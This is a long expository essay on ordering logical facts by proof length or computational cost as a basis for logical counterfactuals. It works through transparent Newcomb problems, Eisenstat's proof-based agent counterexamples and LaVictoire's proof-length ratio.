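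### Satanove's delays

Daniel Satanove doubted that proof length was the only clock that would work. He suggested, among other options, using any strictly increasing function of the observation time. For example, if a proof of length *k* counts as an observation at time *k*² instead of *k*, the times change but the facts stay in the same order.

His other suggestion changes the order by keeping proof length as the clock but delaying every proof of a statement of the form *a* + *b* = *c* by one time step. He thought that this, "or something sort of like this", would probably work as well. A sum and a product that both have proofs of length 10 would no longer tie, because the sum would come one step later. A sum with a proof of length 10 would tie with a product whose proof has length 11, instead of coming before it.

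Changing only the time stamps can break the rule that influence runs forward. If a result at time 11 uses a sum from time 10, delaying the stamps on sums by one round gives the result and its input the same time. Delaying the prover instead avoids this. The prover withholds each new sum for one round, so anything that uses the sum also arrives later. Inputs then always come before the results derived from them, which is Lamport's Clock Condition for structural dependence. The same would be true if the prover withheld products for seven rounds, or sums of odd numbers for a thousand.

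All these clocks prevent circles, but they can give different consequences for the same supposition. In the earlier example, which supposes that 2 = 3, if the prover withholds each new inequality for one round, 1 = 2 enters first and keeps out 1 ≠ 2. If it withholds equalities instead, 1 ≠ 2 enters first and keeps out 1 = 2. Satanove's delay therefore matters for more than time stamps, because many clocks meet the requirement that influence run forward, and the choice among them can settle the counterfactual.

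Satanove concluded that an observation at time *k* should describe how an agent learns new theorems, "rather than some fundamental property of math". He explained to Gallagher that the proof-length clock suits only agents who search breadth-first, trying every proof of one length before any longer proof. Few reasoners work like this. Someone who wants to know 417 × 596 multiplies the numbers without first checking every shorter string of symbols for a proof.

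On Satanove's view, each reasoner has her own clock, and a fact's time is when she settles it. If she works out 417 × 596 in the morning and 251 × 622 in the afternoon, the first comes earlier for her, but it comes later for a colleague who does them in the opposite order. This difference is acceptable because the order is no longer meant to describe the products themselves. Ties also disappear if the reasoner settles one fact at a time. Since she cannot use a result before she has it, the results she uses always come before the ones she derives from them.

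A drawback of using a reasoner's own clock is that logical time then differs between reasoners. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes this problem for a view on which an agent's options are open only because she has not yet worked out which one she will take. A later version of the agent, or an outsider with more computing power, may already have worked it out. An option can therefore be open from one point of view and closed from another, which makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well. Under the cost order, everyone who accepted the same proof system and measure of cost would agree about which facts came first.

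### An objective order or a subjective one

Eisenstat sees problems with both objective and subjective orders of logical facts. An objective order would have to put one of the two products first, or explain what their tie means, and any answer looks arbitrary. A subjective order, based on what the agent knows, has a reason for each placement, but he thinks it gives wrong answers when the agent must reason as if something she already knows were false.

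*Sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals*, which its author calls a rough sketch, supports the subjective option. It proposes an "Epistemic Criterion" that accepts a logical counterfactual only if it is consistent with what the agent knows. This fits how people usually deliberate. An agent who has not yet decided does not know what she will do, so she can consider each option without contradicting what she knows, while everything she has already learned stays fixed.

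Eisenstat's main example against it is the transparent Newcomb problem, Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only Box B on seeing it full, and is empty otherwise. The agent looks at both boxes and then takes either Box B alone or both.

The prediction concerns what the agent would do if she saw a full box, even if she ends up seeing an empty one. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* explains why the rule cannot simply be to fill Box B for agents who end up taking only that box. Some agents would take both boxes if Box B were full, and only Box B if it were empty. Whatever the predictor does with such an agent, she does the opposite of what the rule requires. Under the actual rule, a predictor who makes no mistakes has a definite instruction for each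 type of agent:

| If Box B is full, the agent takes | If Box B is empty, the agent takes | Box B is | She receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| only B | only B | full | $1,000,000 |
| only B | both | full | $1,000,000 |
| both | only B | empty | $0 |
| both | both | empty | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory ranks actions by their effects. It recommends that an agent who sees a full Box B take both boxes, because nothing she does now can empty Box B and the second box adds $1,000. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by what they would be evidence for. In the original problem it recommends taking one box, since that is good evidence that the closed box is full. Here the agent can already see that the box is full, so it too recommends taking both. As Arbital notes, agents who follow evidential decision theory therefore see a full Box B only when the predictor makes a mistake.

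Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that the agent takes both boxes whenever Box B is empty. If she would take only Box B on seeing it full, she can expect

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

If she would take both, she can expect

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Functional decision theory recommends taking only Box B, even when the agent can see the million dollars in it. She reasons that if her decision procedure returned "take both" when she saw a full box, the predictor would very probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. Supposing that she takes both boxes therefore leads her to suppose that Box B is empty, which contradicts what she sees.

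On her own clock, the contents of Box B come before her choice, because she saw them before she settled it, so she must hold them fixed. With the million dollars fixed, taking both boxes gains her $1,000, and she becomes the type of agent for whom the predictor leaves Box B empty. The Epistemic Criterion gives the same result, because an empty Box B is inconsistent with what she knows. To take one box, she needs an ordering that puts the contents after her choice even though she learned them first. A cost order at least does not change when she looks inside the box, because looking does not change the length of any proof.

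An example in Arbital, credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota, shows how an agent can observe something that depends on a choice she has yet to make. Suppose she has until the evening to choose, and resolves to take only Box B if the stock market rises that day and both boxes if it falls. A predictor that can foresee her choice must in effect foresee the market too. If she finds Box B full in the morning, she can buy shares, because the full box is evidence that she will take only Box B and therefore that the market will rise. She observes the box before she chooses on her own clock, even though her choice comes earlier in the order of dependence.

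### Ways around the example

Eisenstat considered whether the agent went wrong by learning too much. If she had never looked into Box B, she would face the ordinary Newcomb problem and, under evidential decision theory, take one box. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* discusses a similar escape, in which an agent who follows evidential decision theory commits herself in advance. She must understand the whole situation and have a chance to commit before she learns what is in the boxes. The commitment then comes before the observation on her own clock, and the difficulty disappears. But this does not help an agent who first hears of the problem when she is already looking at a full box. Eisenstat said he had found no loophole of this sort that survived other thought experiments.

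Another response is to accept the advice to take both boxes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in a critique of functional decision theory, disputes the assumption that a pattern of behaviour is rational if those who follow it do better. On the traditional view, one-boxers get rich because the predictor rewards an irrational disposition, and an agent facing two full boxes is sure to get $1,000 more by taking both. The ordinary problem is also still disputed, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that taking both boxes is correct in realistic versions of it.

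For anyone who accepts this, Eisenstat's example is no objection to a subjective order, because the order gives the answer they consider right. But they also have less use for logical time, since causal decision theory already holds the contents fixed using only the ordinary order of causes and effects. Most people who want an ordering of logical facts think an agent's choice can bear on an earlier prediction, and would take one box.

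The example is also harder to dismiss than it looks, because it has the same structure as the hitchhiker in the desert. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares an agent who sees two full boxes to a hitchhiker who has already reached town. The driver has already acted on the prediction, so paying can only cost the hitchhiker money. If he treats the rescue as fixed because he knows it happened, he keeps his money, and a driver who could foresee this would have left him behind. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay but the agent should take both boxes needs to find a relevant difference between the two cases.

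Satanove asked whether one could settle for a theory of logical counterfactuals that works in ordinary cases but fails in strange ones like transparent Newcomb. He thought such a theory might be a useful step towards later ones, as causal decision theory had been. This is a reasonable defence of the reasoner's clock as a provisional tool. But the clock still cannot handle a problem in which an agent learns the prediction before she acts, and predictions are the main reason for wanting logical time.

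A more ambitious fix is to let the agent choose as of an earlier time on her clock. Before she looks, she compares policies and finds that "take only B if it is full" is worth $990,010 and the alternative $11,000. She then follows the better policy whatever she sees. Decision theorists call this approach updateless. It works here because we can easily say which observation she should set aside. With logical facts in general, it is less clear how far back she should go. If she goes back too far, she has not yet worked out the arithmetic she needs to understand the predictor, but if she doesn't go back far enough, she may already know the prediction.

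Eisenstat concluded that an agent should sometimes reason from the assumption that something she knows to be true is false. He thought it would be odd to call such reasoning "epistemic", since it depends on more than the probabilities she assigns to statements, and that going further would require a richer idea of what an agent is. He also distrusted his own dilemma, saying that the words "subjective" and "objective" carry many assumptions and that the answer probably lies in something that feels like a third option.

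One candidate ordering puts the agent's decision before every other fact, regardless of cost or knowledge. The contents of Box B then come after her choice, even if she has already seen them. Eisenstat observed that any such ordering works wherever proof-based updateless decision theory works. In that theory, agents choose by what they can prove would follow from each action. But under such an ordering, everything that provably follows from an action counts as an effect of it, and in Eisenstat's first counterexample, an action has a provable consequence that is not, intuitively, one of its effects.

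## Whether cheaper facts are the ones others depend on

Ordering facts by how hard they are to compute or prove can serve as logical time only if the easier facts tend to be the ones that other facts depend on. Eisenstat sees a connection between a fact being easy to settle, depending on little while supporting a lot, and coming early. Simple sums such as 2 + 1 = 3 fit this pattern, since they are easy and appear in many longer calculations. But even small circuits can produce exceptions, and Eisenstat found examples with agents in which a short proof derives a cause from its effect.

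### An AND gate and an XOR gate

Let *q* be the number of odd primes below a billion. Its value is 50,847,533, which is odd, but every known way of finding out whether *q* is odd takes a long calculation.

A product of two whole numbers is odd exactly when both are odd, so the oddness of a product behaves like the output of an AND gate, which is true only if both inputs are true. Let the first input be "*q* is odd", which is true but takes a lot of computation to establish, and the second be "4 is odd", which is false and easy to refute. The output is then "4*q* is odd". This is false because 4 is even and every multiple of an even number is even, a proof only a few lines longer than the refutation of "4 is odd". Ordering facts by computational cost therefore puts the output before its first input.

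A program might count the odd primes below a billion, multiply the count *q* by 4 and check whether the result is odd. Its answer depends structurally on *q*, but the cost order puts the answer first, because proving that 4*q* is even takes less computation than finding *q*. This violates Lamport's Clock Condition for structural dependence. The answer does not depend counterfactually on *q*, because 4*q* would be even whatever *q* was.

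*Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* has an example with the same structure, a bet on a coin toss. The equation is W = B × H, where B is 1 if the gambler bets, H is 1 if the coin lands heads, and W is 1 if she wins the money. If she doesn't bet, anyone can tell before the toss that she won't win, even though the toss is still an input in the equation. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow holds that such an equation represents causes correctly only if, among other things, every combination of inputs is possible. Mathematical facts don't meet this condition, since 4 cannot be odd.

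A defender of this ordering can reply that the shortest proof that 4*q* is even never uses the oddness of *q*. But the program took a different route, and the easiest route can change with the supposition. If 4 were odd, 4*q* would be odd exactly when *q* was, so finding the parity of 4*q* would take about as much work as finding the parity of *q*. Someone who worked through the facts in their original order would then reach the parity of 4*q* before the parity of *q*, which it depends on.

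An XOR gate's output is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. Similarly, the sum of two whole numbers is odd exactly when one of them is odd and the other is even. Let *p* be the number of primes below a billion, and let *q* be the number of those that are odd. The only even prime is 2, so *p* = *q* + 1. The inputs "*q* is odd" and "1 is odd" are both true, so the output "*p* is odd" is false.

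The facts that *p* is even and that *q* is odd can each be derived from the other in a few lines. If each derivation adds at most 20 lines, and the shortest proof that *q* is odd has a million, then the shortest proof that *p* is even has between 999,980 and 1,000,020. Which fact has the shorter proof or takes less computation depends on overhead. Defining "odd prime" takes more symbols than defining "prime", but a count that skips the even numbers has fewer cases to check.

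One program might find *p* by counting the odd primes and adding 1, while another finds *q* by counting all the primes and subtracting 1. In the first program, the fact about *p* depends structurally on the fact about *q*, and in the second the dependence is reversed. Any order that puts one fact first is therefore wrong for one of the programs. Ordering facts only when they differ by some margin avoids this error by leaving the pair unordered, but then the order doesn't show which fact depends on the other in either program.

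### Keeping the cheaper facts

Ordering facts by computational cost or proof length suggests a way to work out what would follow if a fact F were false. One keeps every fact that comes before F, replaces F with its negation, and derives the rest again.

In *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds*, Garrabrant studies rules of this general kind. He treats a counterfactual world as a set of sentences, which need not be consistent, and his rules choose the highest-ranked world in which a given supposition holds. A commenter suggests interpreting a world's rank as the time at which it first diverges from the real world, so that the highest-ranked world is the one that diverges last. If time is measured by cost, a world in which F is false must diverge no later than F, so at best it agrees with reality about every fact with a lower cost than F.

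This matches some of the ways people reason about false mathematics. A commenter on *An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior* says that setting the trillionth digit of π to 2 would not change the things he takes for granted, such as typical properties of the real numbers. Much less comes before a fact that is very easy to compute or prove. *Sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals* points out that setting 2 + 2 = 5 in arithmetic would change the results of basically all sums, since one can rewrite them to include 2 + 2. The recipe is consistent with this to the extent that it leaves nearly all sums open to revision.

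The recipe goes wrong for the XOR gate. Suppose "*p* is even" is slightly harder to establish than "*q* is odd", and we ask what would follow if *p* were odd. The recipe keeps the easier fact that *q* is odd, along with *p* = *q* + 1, which is much easier to establish than either. But together these imply that *p* is even, which contradicts the assumption that *p* is odd.

If we measure proof length in symbols, every supposition of this kind produces a contradiction almost at once unless F is an axiom. If the shortest proof of F ends by applying modus ponens to two earlier lines, A and A → F, then both lines have shorter proofs than F. The recipe therefore keeps both, and together they imply F in one step.

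Gallagher's simplest form of censoring would stop a prover from adding F, whose negation is already in the set, but not from deriving other false statements. From "not F" the prover can infer F → Z for any statement Z. It can combine this with A → F to get A → Z, and then use A to get Z, without F ever appearing as a line. If Z is false but much harder to refute than F, nothing in the kept set blocks this. The prover can derive "not Z" the same way, so the result depends on which of the two it derives first.

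The sharp cutoff causes another difficulty. Suppose that F takes 100 steps to settle, φ takes 60, ψ takes 70, and "φ and ψ" takes 140. The recipe keeps both φ and ψ but leaves "φ and ψ" open to revision. *An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior* notes that if counterfactual worlds are made of true and false sentences, φ and ψ will both be true in some of them while "φ and ψ" is false. It proposes smoothing the cutoff by giving each sentence a probability.

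Contradictory premises eventually prove everything, so the recipe needs another way to choose between Z and its negation. One option is to choose whichever has a much shorter proof, an idea researchers had already tried in a different form.

### Garrabrant's conjecture

At a workshop in May 2015, Garrabrant conjectured that if A → B has a much shorter proof than A → ¬B, then B is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of A. For example, computer scientists have a short proof that if 3SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas, has a polynomial-time algorithm, then P = NP. They have no comparably short proof that P would then differ from NP. So by the conjecture, P = NP would follow if 3SAT had such an algorithm, whether or not it has one.

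Garrabrant deliberately left the conjecture informal. He had no definition of a legitimate counterfactual consequence, he let "much shorter" mean half as long for the time being, and he didn't fix a proof system. He offered the comparison only as a sufficient condition. Most participants expected the conjecture to be false, and when they couldn't find a good counterexample, they nicknamed it the "Trolljecture".

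The conjecture compares the proofs of two conditionals that start from the same supposition, whereas a cost order compares the cost of A with the cost of B. The two can disagree. For example, there are short proofs from "*q* is even" to "*p* is odd" and back, but only long proofs from either statement to the negation of the other. The conjecture therefore makes each statement a consequence of the other, while a cost order puts one of them first. *Counterfactual Induction* builds a similar idea into logical induction. In the comments, a reader asks what happens when there are short proofs both ways. The reply is that if both statements also have relatively long disproofs, supposing either one gives the other a high value.

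So a refutation of Garrabrant's conjecture does not by itself refute the cost order. But it matters for the recipe, because A → B is itself a logical fact with a place in that order. Suppose that A is false and that A → B comes before the refutation of A in the cost order. The recipe then keeps A → B when someone supposes A, and B follows in one step. If A depends on B and not the other way round, the recipe gives a wrong answer here too.

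### Eisenstat's counterexample

*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an agent who returns either 1 or 2 and receives a payoff. Here, "act" means the number she returns and "pay" means the payoff.

- If act = 2, then pay = 5.
- If act = 1, then pay = 10 if PA is consistent, and pay = 0 if it is not.
- The agent returns 1 if PA proves "act = 1 → pay = 10", and otherwise returns 2.

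(No program could carry out the tests for consistency and provability in general, but arithmetic can define them.) She returns 2 and receives 5. Since PA is consistent, it seems that she would have received 10 if she had returned 1. But PA proves that act = 1 → pay = 0, as follows. Work in PA and suppose that act = 1 but pay is not 0.

1. PA is consistent, because otherwise returning 1 would pay 0.
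2. Since the agent returned 1, her search succeeded, so PA proves "act = 1 → pay = 10".
3. PA can check that this proof exists and that the agent returns 1 when it does. So PA proves "act = 1", and hence "pay = 10".
4. Since PA is consistent, it does not also prove "act = 1 → pay = 0", which would give a second, incompatible payoff.
5. A theory that does not prove "act = 1 → pay = 0" stays consistent if we add the statement that act = 1 and pay is not 0.

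That statement is the one we supposed at the start. So PA together with this supposition proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do that. The supposition therefore contradicts PA, so PA proves "act = 1 → pay = 0".

PA does not prove the opposite conditional, that if act = 1 then pay is not 0. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's search would succeed, and she would return 1 and receive 0. PA cannot rule this out, because it cannot prove its own consistency. The original conditional therefore has a proof and the opposite one has none, which satisfies any definition of "much shorter". Garrabrant's conjecture then implies that if the agent had returned 1, she would have received 0 and, by the same comparison, PA would have been inconsistent.

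Eisenstat considers both conclusions intuitively wrong. He says that even someone unsure what would have happened might put some probability on each payoff, and that it is surprising for a theory of counterfactuals to be certain of the less intuitive one. Benja Fallenstein pointed to another counterexample. The payoff for returning 1 is 10 unless PA proves that the agent doesn't return 1, in which case it is 0. The payoff for returning 2 is 5. PA also proves in this example that returning 1 would give a payoff of 0.

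*Troll Bridge* retells Eisenstat's example as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if and only if she crosses for a dumb reason. Crossing corresponds to returning 1, and the dumb reason to PA being inconsistent.

In the bounded version, the agent searches only for proofs of at most *n* symbols, and both conditionals are provable. The argument for "act = 1 → pay = 0" still works, and its length grows only in proportion to log *n*, since the proof has to include *n*. For *n* = 10¹², log *n* is about 40. PA can also prove "act = 1 → pay = 10" by tracing the agent's search to the end, confirming that she returns 2, and using the fact that a conditional with a false premise is true. But this proof must have more than *n* symbols, because otherwise she would have found it and returned 1.

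The recipe also gives the wrong payoff here. PA has no refutation of "act = 1" much shorter than *n* symbols, since one would also give a short enough proof of "act = 1 → pay = 10". For large *n*, the conditional "act = 1 → pay = 0" therefore has a far shorter proof than the fact that the agent returns 2. The recipe keeps the conditional, and supposing that she returns 1 gives a payoff of 0 in one step. (The conditional with payoff 10 needs about as long a proof as the fact that she returns 2, so whether the recipe keeps it too depends on overhead.) The recipe does not keep Con_PA, which has no proof in PA, so its proof length counts as infinite.

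### From the action back to its cause

Eisenstat traces the problem to step 2, which infers from the agent's action that her search succeeded. The inference is logically valid, but he calls it "causally backwards" because the search causes the action. Intervening on the action in a causal model would cut the arrows from its causes, so the change could spread only to its effects. The agent's search would still fail, PA would still be consistent, and she would receive 10.

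A proof can use modus ponens to reason from effect to cause as well as from cause to effect. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses graphical models and proof search as separate approaches to suppositions that contradict logic. In Eisenstat's example the two approaches give different answers, and he says that nobody yet has a good logical counterpart to cutting the arrows in a graphical model.

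Ordering facts by computational cost or proof length would supply a counterpart if it reliably put the search before the action. But the agent returns 1 exactly when her search succeeds, so the search's outcome and her action can each be derived from the other in a few lines, like the facts about *p* and *q*. The two are therefore nearly equal by either measure, and which comes first depends on overhead.

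One could defend the conclusion that PA would be inconsistent by making counterfactuals relative to a state of knowledge. PA does not prove its own consistency, so perhaps an agent who reasons in PA can regard that consistency as something she controls. Eisenstat considered this defence unsatisfactory because PA proves that the consequences of returning 1 are bad, as though her action affected the consistency of arithmetic through some mechanism. If PA simply lacked the relevant information, he would expect it to leave those consequences open.

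Demski's later argument in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* challenges this diagnosis more generally. Demski argues that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones, because an agent whose expectations differ can fall victim to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Conditional probabilities also allow inference from effects to causes, so someone who accepts this argument cannot reject step 2 merely because it runs backwards. If backward inferences are legitimate, the facts an agent's choice bears on need not come after it in any order, and there is less reason to want logical time.

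### LaVictoire's ratio of proof lengths

Patrick LaVictoire, with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell, tried to rescue the conjecture by changing the axioms and replacing the comparison of two conditionals with a ratio. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* writes *d*_S(φ) for the length of the shortest proof of φ from a set of axioms S. The value of φ is then

ν_S(φ) = *d*_S(¬φ) / (*d*_S(¬φ) + *d*_S(φ)).

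LaVictoire interprets this number as the "probability" that φ would hold if S did. If only φ has a proof, the value is 1. The proof lengths matter only when S is inconsistent and therefore proves both φ and its negation. If the shortest proof of φ has 100 symbols and the shortest proof of its negation has 9,900, the value is 0.99.

For the first counterexample, LaVictoire adds Con_PA and the false statement act = 1 to the axioms of PA. These axioms give a short proof that pay = 10, which only requires looking up the payoff for returning 1 when PA is consistent. The proof he finds for pay = 0 is longer because it has to prove Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, use the theorem to show that the agent returns 2 if PA is consistent, and derive pay = 0 from the contradiction with act = 1. He concludes that a payoff of 10 has a value near 1 and a payoff of 0 a value near 0, but says he may have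 missed a much shorter proof. He says the same reasoning works for Fallenstein's example.

This success depends on what counts as an axiom. A commenter observes that mathematicians add useful theorems to the facts they start from, and that the inconsistency is much easier to spot if Gödel's theorem is already among them. Suppose, for illustration, that the proof of pay = 10 takes 50 lines and the proof of pay = 0 takes 5,000. The value of pay = 10 is then 0.99. If adding Gödel's theorem as an axiom cuts the second proof to 150 lines, the value falls to 0.75, even though Gödel's theorem already followed from the old axioms.

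LaVictoire stated the revised conjecture for agents and payoffs defined by what various theories can prove. He replaced Con_PA with a series of ever stronger consistency axioms, and proposed that once these are strong enough, the right payoff for each action is the one with a high value. The claim concerned how an outside observer should judge the agent. He left open what an agent that used the ratio would do.

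A commenter showed that two different payoffs cannot both have values much above 2/3 for the same action. Let D be the length of the shortest contradiction. Proofs of "pay = 10" and "pay = 0", together with a short proof that 10 is not 0, make a contradiction, so at least one of the two proofs has a length of about D/2 or more. Any negation has a proof of about D symbols at most, because everything follows from a contradiction. The value of the payoff with the longer proof is therefore at most about

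D / (D + D/2) = 2/3.

If it takes a long proof to show that the two payoffs differ, the limit is weaker.

In other respects, the values do not behave like probabilities. LaVictoire considers two statements, φ and θ, whose proofs are unrelated to each other and to the contradiction in S. To put numbers on his example, suppose the shortest proof of a contradiction takes 600 symbols, that of φ takes 300 and that of θ takes 200, so that proving "φ and θ" takes about 500. Proving the negation of any of these three statements takes about 600. The value of φ is then 600/900, or about 0.67, and the value of "φ and θ" is 600/1,100, or about 0.55. "φ but not θ" takes about 600 symbols to prove and at least 200 to refute, so its value is at least 0.25. φ is true exactly when one of these last two statements is true, so their probabilities would add up to that of φ, but their values add up to at least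 0.79.

*Counterfactual Induction* met a similar problem with values based on the lengths of disproofs. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and any statement that one of a given set of one, two or three events will happen has a value of about 1/2. The four statements about sets of three then have values that add up to about 2, but ordinary probabilities would add up to 3, because each event appears in three of the statements. *Counterfactual Induction* therefore replaces ordinary probabilities with looser "valuations", which let "one of these will happen" have less than the combined value of the separate events.

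The ratio also limits how confident anyone can be about a contradictory supposition. If the shortest contradiction has length N, every value lies between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2), or between 0.1 and 0.9 when N = 8. LaVictoire thinks this may be an advantage, since a mathematician can reason fairly confidently about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but can hardly say anything about a world in which 1 + 1 = 3. He notes that naive set theory does not fit this pattern, because mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently in it before Bertrand Russell found his paradox, although its axioms lead quickly to a contradiction. A commenter suggests measuring distance by how soon a particular search procedure reaches a statement, which would account for how slowly human mathematicians noticed the paradox, but would again make the order depend on the reasoner instead of on computational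 cost or proof length.

### The second counterexample

Eisenstat then found a counterexample to a stronger version of the revised conjecture, one that adds the soundness of PA instead of its consistency. Soundness means that whatever PA proves is true. The example needs a statement X that can be neither proved nor disproved in fewer than L symbols, even with the soundness of PA as an extra axiom. X is unrelated to the agent and may be true, false or undecidable.

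For example, let X be "*q* is even", which is false, and assume that settling it takes at least L symbols. The agent now chooses between *a* and *b*. Choosing *b* yields 5, while choosing *a* yields 10 if *q* is even and 0 if *q* is odd. She chooses *a* if PA has a proof of fewer than L symbols that choosing *a* yields 10, and otherwise chooses *b*. If there were such a proof, she would choose *a* and receive 10, so *q* would be even. Since *q* is odd, she finds no such proof, chooses *b* and receives 5.

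If she had chosen *a*, it seems that she would have received 0. But suppose that she chooses *a*, and take the soundness of PA as an axiom. By her definition, PA must have a short proof that choosing *a* yields 10. Since PA is sound, she receives 10. This argument takes a few lines and doesn't require examining any primes.

Proving from the same premises that she receives 0 would require showing that *q* is odd. Eisenstat grants that this part is less certain, because the premises include the false statement that she chooses *a*, and false premises can produce unexpected shortcuts. But if X has nothing to do with the decision, the shortest proof of a zero payoff should be at least about L symbols long. If the proof of 10 takes 200 symbols and the proof of 0 takes a million, the value of a payoff of 10 is about 0.9998. A payoff of 10 is wrong, and it implies that the number of odd primes below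 a billion would have been even if the agent had chosen differently.

LaVictoire added a note to his post saying that his version of the conjecture fails too, citing Eisenstat's example. Eisenstat said there was nothing deep about the example, because it is easy to generate statements that are difficult to evaluate. One could replace the count of primes with a statement that no accepted theory settles, or with a hard puzzle in propositional logic.

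A commenter on *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* doubted that the ratio gets the example wrong. A payoff of 10 seemed to him to follow clearly from the premises, by reasoning back from the action to the mathematical facts that must have produced it. He then had second thoughts, because such backward reasoning had broken the original conjecture. He also considered replacing every copy of the agent's code in the description of the situation with the chosen action and working out the result, but this would miss a different program that decides by checking the same mathematical facts. In the end he kept the revised conjecture as the best candidate for objective counterfactuals, because some reasoning back from actions to mathematical facts seems necessary to handle related programs.

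He has a point about related programs. Suppose an agent and her predictor use differently written programs, and each outputs "yes" exactly when *q* is odd. If we suppose that the agent outputs "no", we may want to infer that the predictor does too, and the obvious way is to reason back from her output to *q* and then forward to the predictor's output. In Eisenstat's example, the same kind of backward step from her choice leads to a false conclusion about *q*. Both inferences are short, so proof length gives no reason to accept one and reject the other. To separate them, someone would have to specify which facts may change when the agent's output does, and the cost order was supposed to provide that information.

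Backward reasoning also explains why an ordering that puts the agent's action before every other fact fails on Eisenstat's first counterexample, as he remarks. No earlier fact is held fixed, so the inference from the action to a successful search is allowed, and the consistency of PA counts as something the agent can destroy by returning 1.

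## What the ordering tells an agent to do

To make choices using a cost order, an agent needs a rule. The simplest treats facts lower in the order than her own decision as fixed, and facts higher in the order as open to influence. Let D be the fact of what her decision procedure outputs in her situation.

1. Hold fixed every fact F with cost(F) < cost(D).
2. For each action she could take, suppose that D is that action, and work out again every fact with cost(F) > cost(D) that matters to the payoff.
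3. Take the action with the best result.

Demski comes close to this when he remarks that one can formulate counterfactuals to match an ordering by time of proof, though he does not spell out a rule. The agent also has to know roughly how much computation her own decision takes. If she has a fixed number of computing steps, she can use that as an estimate, but if she thinks until she is satisfied, she learns her decision's place in the order only when she finishes.

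### A predictor that computes less than the agent

Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem, called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent can run the predictor's whole program but the predictor cannot run hers. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how she makes decisions. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes it as a problem in which more computing power appears to hurt the agent.

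Suppose the prediction takes a million steps and her decision takes a billion. The prediction is then the earlier fact, so she holds it fixed. Taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the closed box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty, so she takes both. The predictor can follow this argument without running her program, so it leaves the closed box empty and she receives $1,000.

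Now suppose she decides in 100,000 steps. Her decision then comes before the prediction, so she can influence it. She concludes that if she takes one box, the predictor foresees this and fills the box, so she takes one box and receives $1,000,000. If someone then adds an idle loop that makes her wait ten million steps before she answers, her decision comes after the prediction, and under the rule she takes both boxes. The loop costs her $999,000, even though it is irrelevant to the boxes and the predictor.

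Measuring by the shortest proof instead of running time removes this effect, since a proof can usually deal with an idle loop in a few lines, but it also changes the original case. If the predictor works by finding a 500-symbol proof that she takes both boxes, that proof also proves D, so D's shortest proof is at most 500 symbols however long she spends thinking. The obvious way to prove what the predictor outputs is to write out that proof and check it, which takes more than 500 symbols. The prediction is then no longer clearly earlier than the decision, so the rule no longer clearly has her take both boxes. The prediction may still come first if the predictor judges people by their faces, since that may need only a short calculation, while nobody has a short proof of what the agent will do.

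She may not learn from experience to abandon the rule. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and smaller sums, $1 in one box and either $10 or nothing in the other. Suppose she believes her choice has no bearing on the contents. If she takes one box as an experiment and finds $10, she concludes both boxes would have given her $11. Since she did not take both, nothing she sees later contradicts this. The rival hypothesis, that one box pays $10 and both pay $1, matches every payoff she receives, but Demski suspects she could go on rejecting it forever. Bets that are void when their condition is false might avoid this problem, because a bet about taking both boxes would lapse in any round where she took one.

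### A predictor with stronger axioms

A predictor can also get ahead of an agent by using a stronger theory, in which it finds shorter proofs. Demski describes the resulting puzzle. In the agent's weaker theory, the predictor's output has a short proof, so she places it before her decision and thinks she cannot influence it. From outside, we can see that agents who act as if they control the prediction do better.

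*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through a case of this kind, using a formal model due to Vladimir Slepnev. The predictor searches all proofs of up to N symbols in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory with the axiom of choice, for a proof of what the agent does. It fills the closed box only if it finds a proof that she takes one box. The agent searches through proofs in PA of any length. She looks first for a proof that one of her actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which she finds one. (She needs an oracle, because no program can finish an unlimited search that fails.)

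The predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove its outcome by listing every step.

- If the predictor fills the box, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. She finds this proof in her first search and takes both.
- If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000. It does not prove that either action yields more, because she would then act on that proof and receive less than it promised, and PA would have proved something false. So she takes both again.

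ZFC proves that PA is sound, so this whole argument is short in ZFC. The predictor therefore finds a proof that she takes both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty and she receives $1,000.

PA cannot reproduce the argument, because the argument relies on certain statements having no proof in PA. Proving that would amount to proving PA's consistency, which PA cannot do. PA therefore cannot prove how the agent's search ends when the result depends on failing to find a proof. In ZFC, her decision has a proof of at most N symbols. Her decision therefore appears later than the prediction in PA but close to it in ZFC.

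The outcome changes if the agent and predictor swap theories and search limits, so that she searches ZFC-proofs up to a fixed length and the predictor searches PA-proofs of any length. ZFC has a short proof that she takes one box exactly when PA proves that she does. If PA proves that she takes one box, she does, because PA is sound. If she takes one box, PA can prove it by listing the steps of her search, which is now finite. She can therefore prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so she takes one box. The predictor eventually finds a PA-proof that she does and fills the box.

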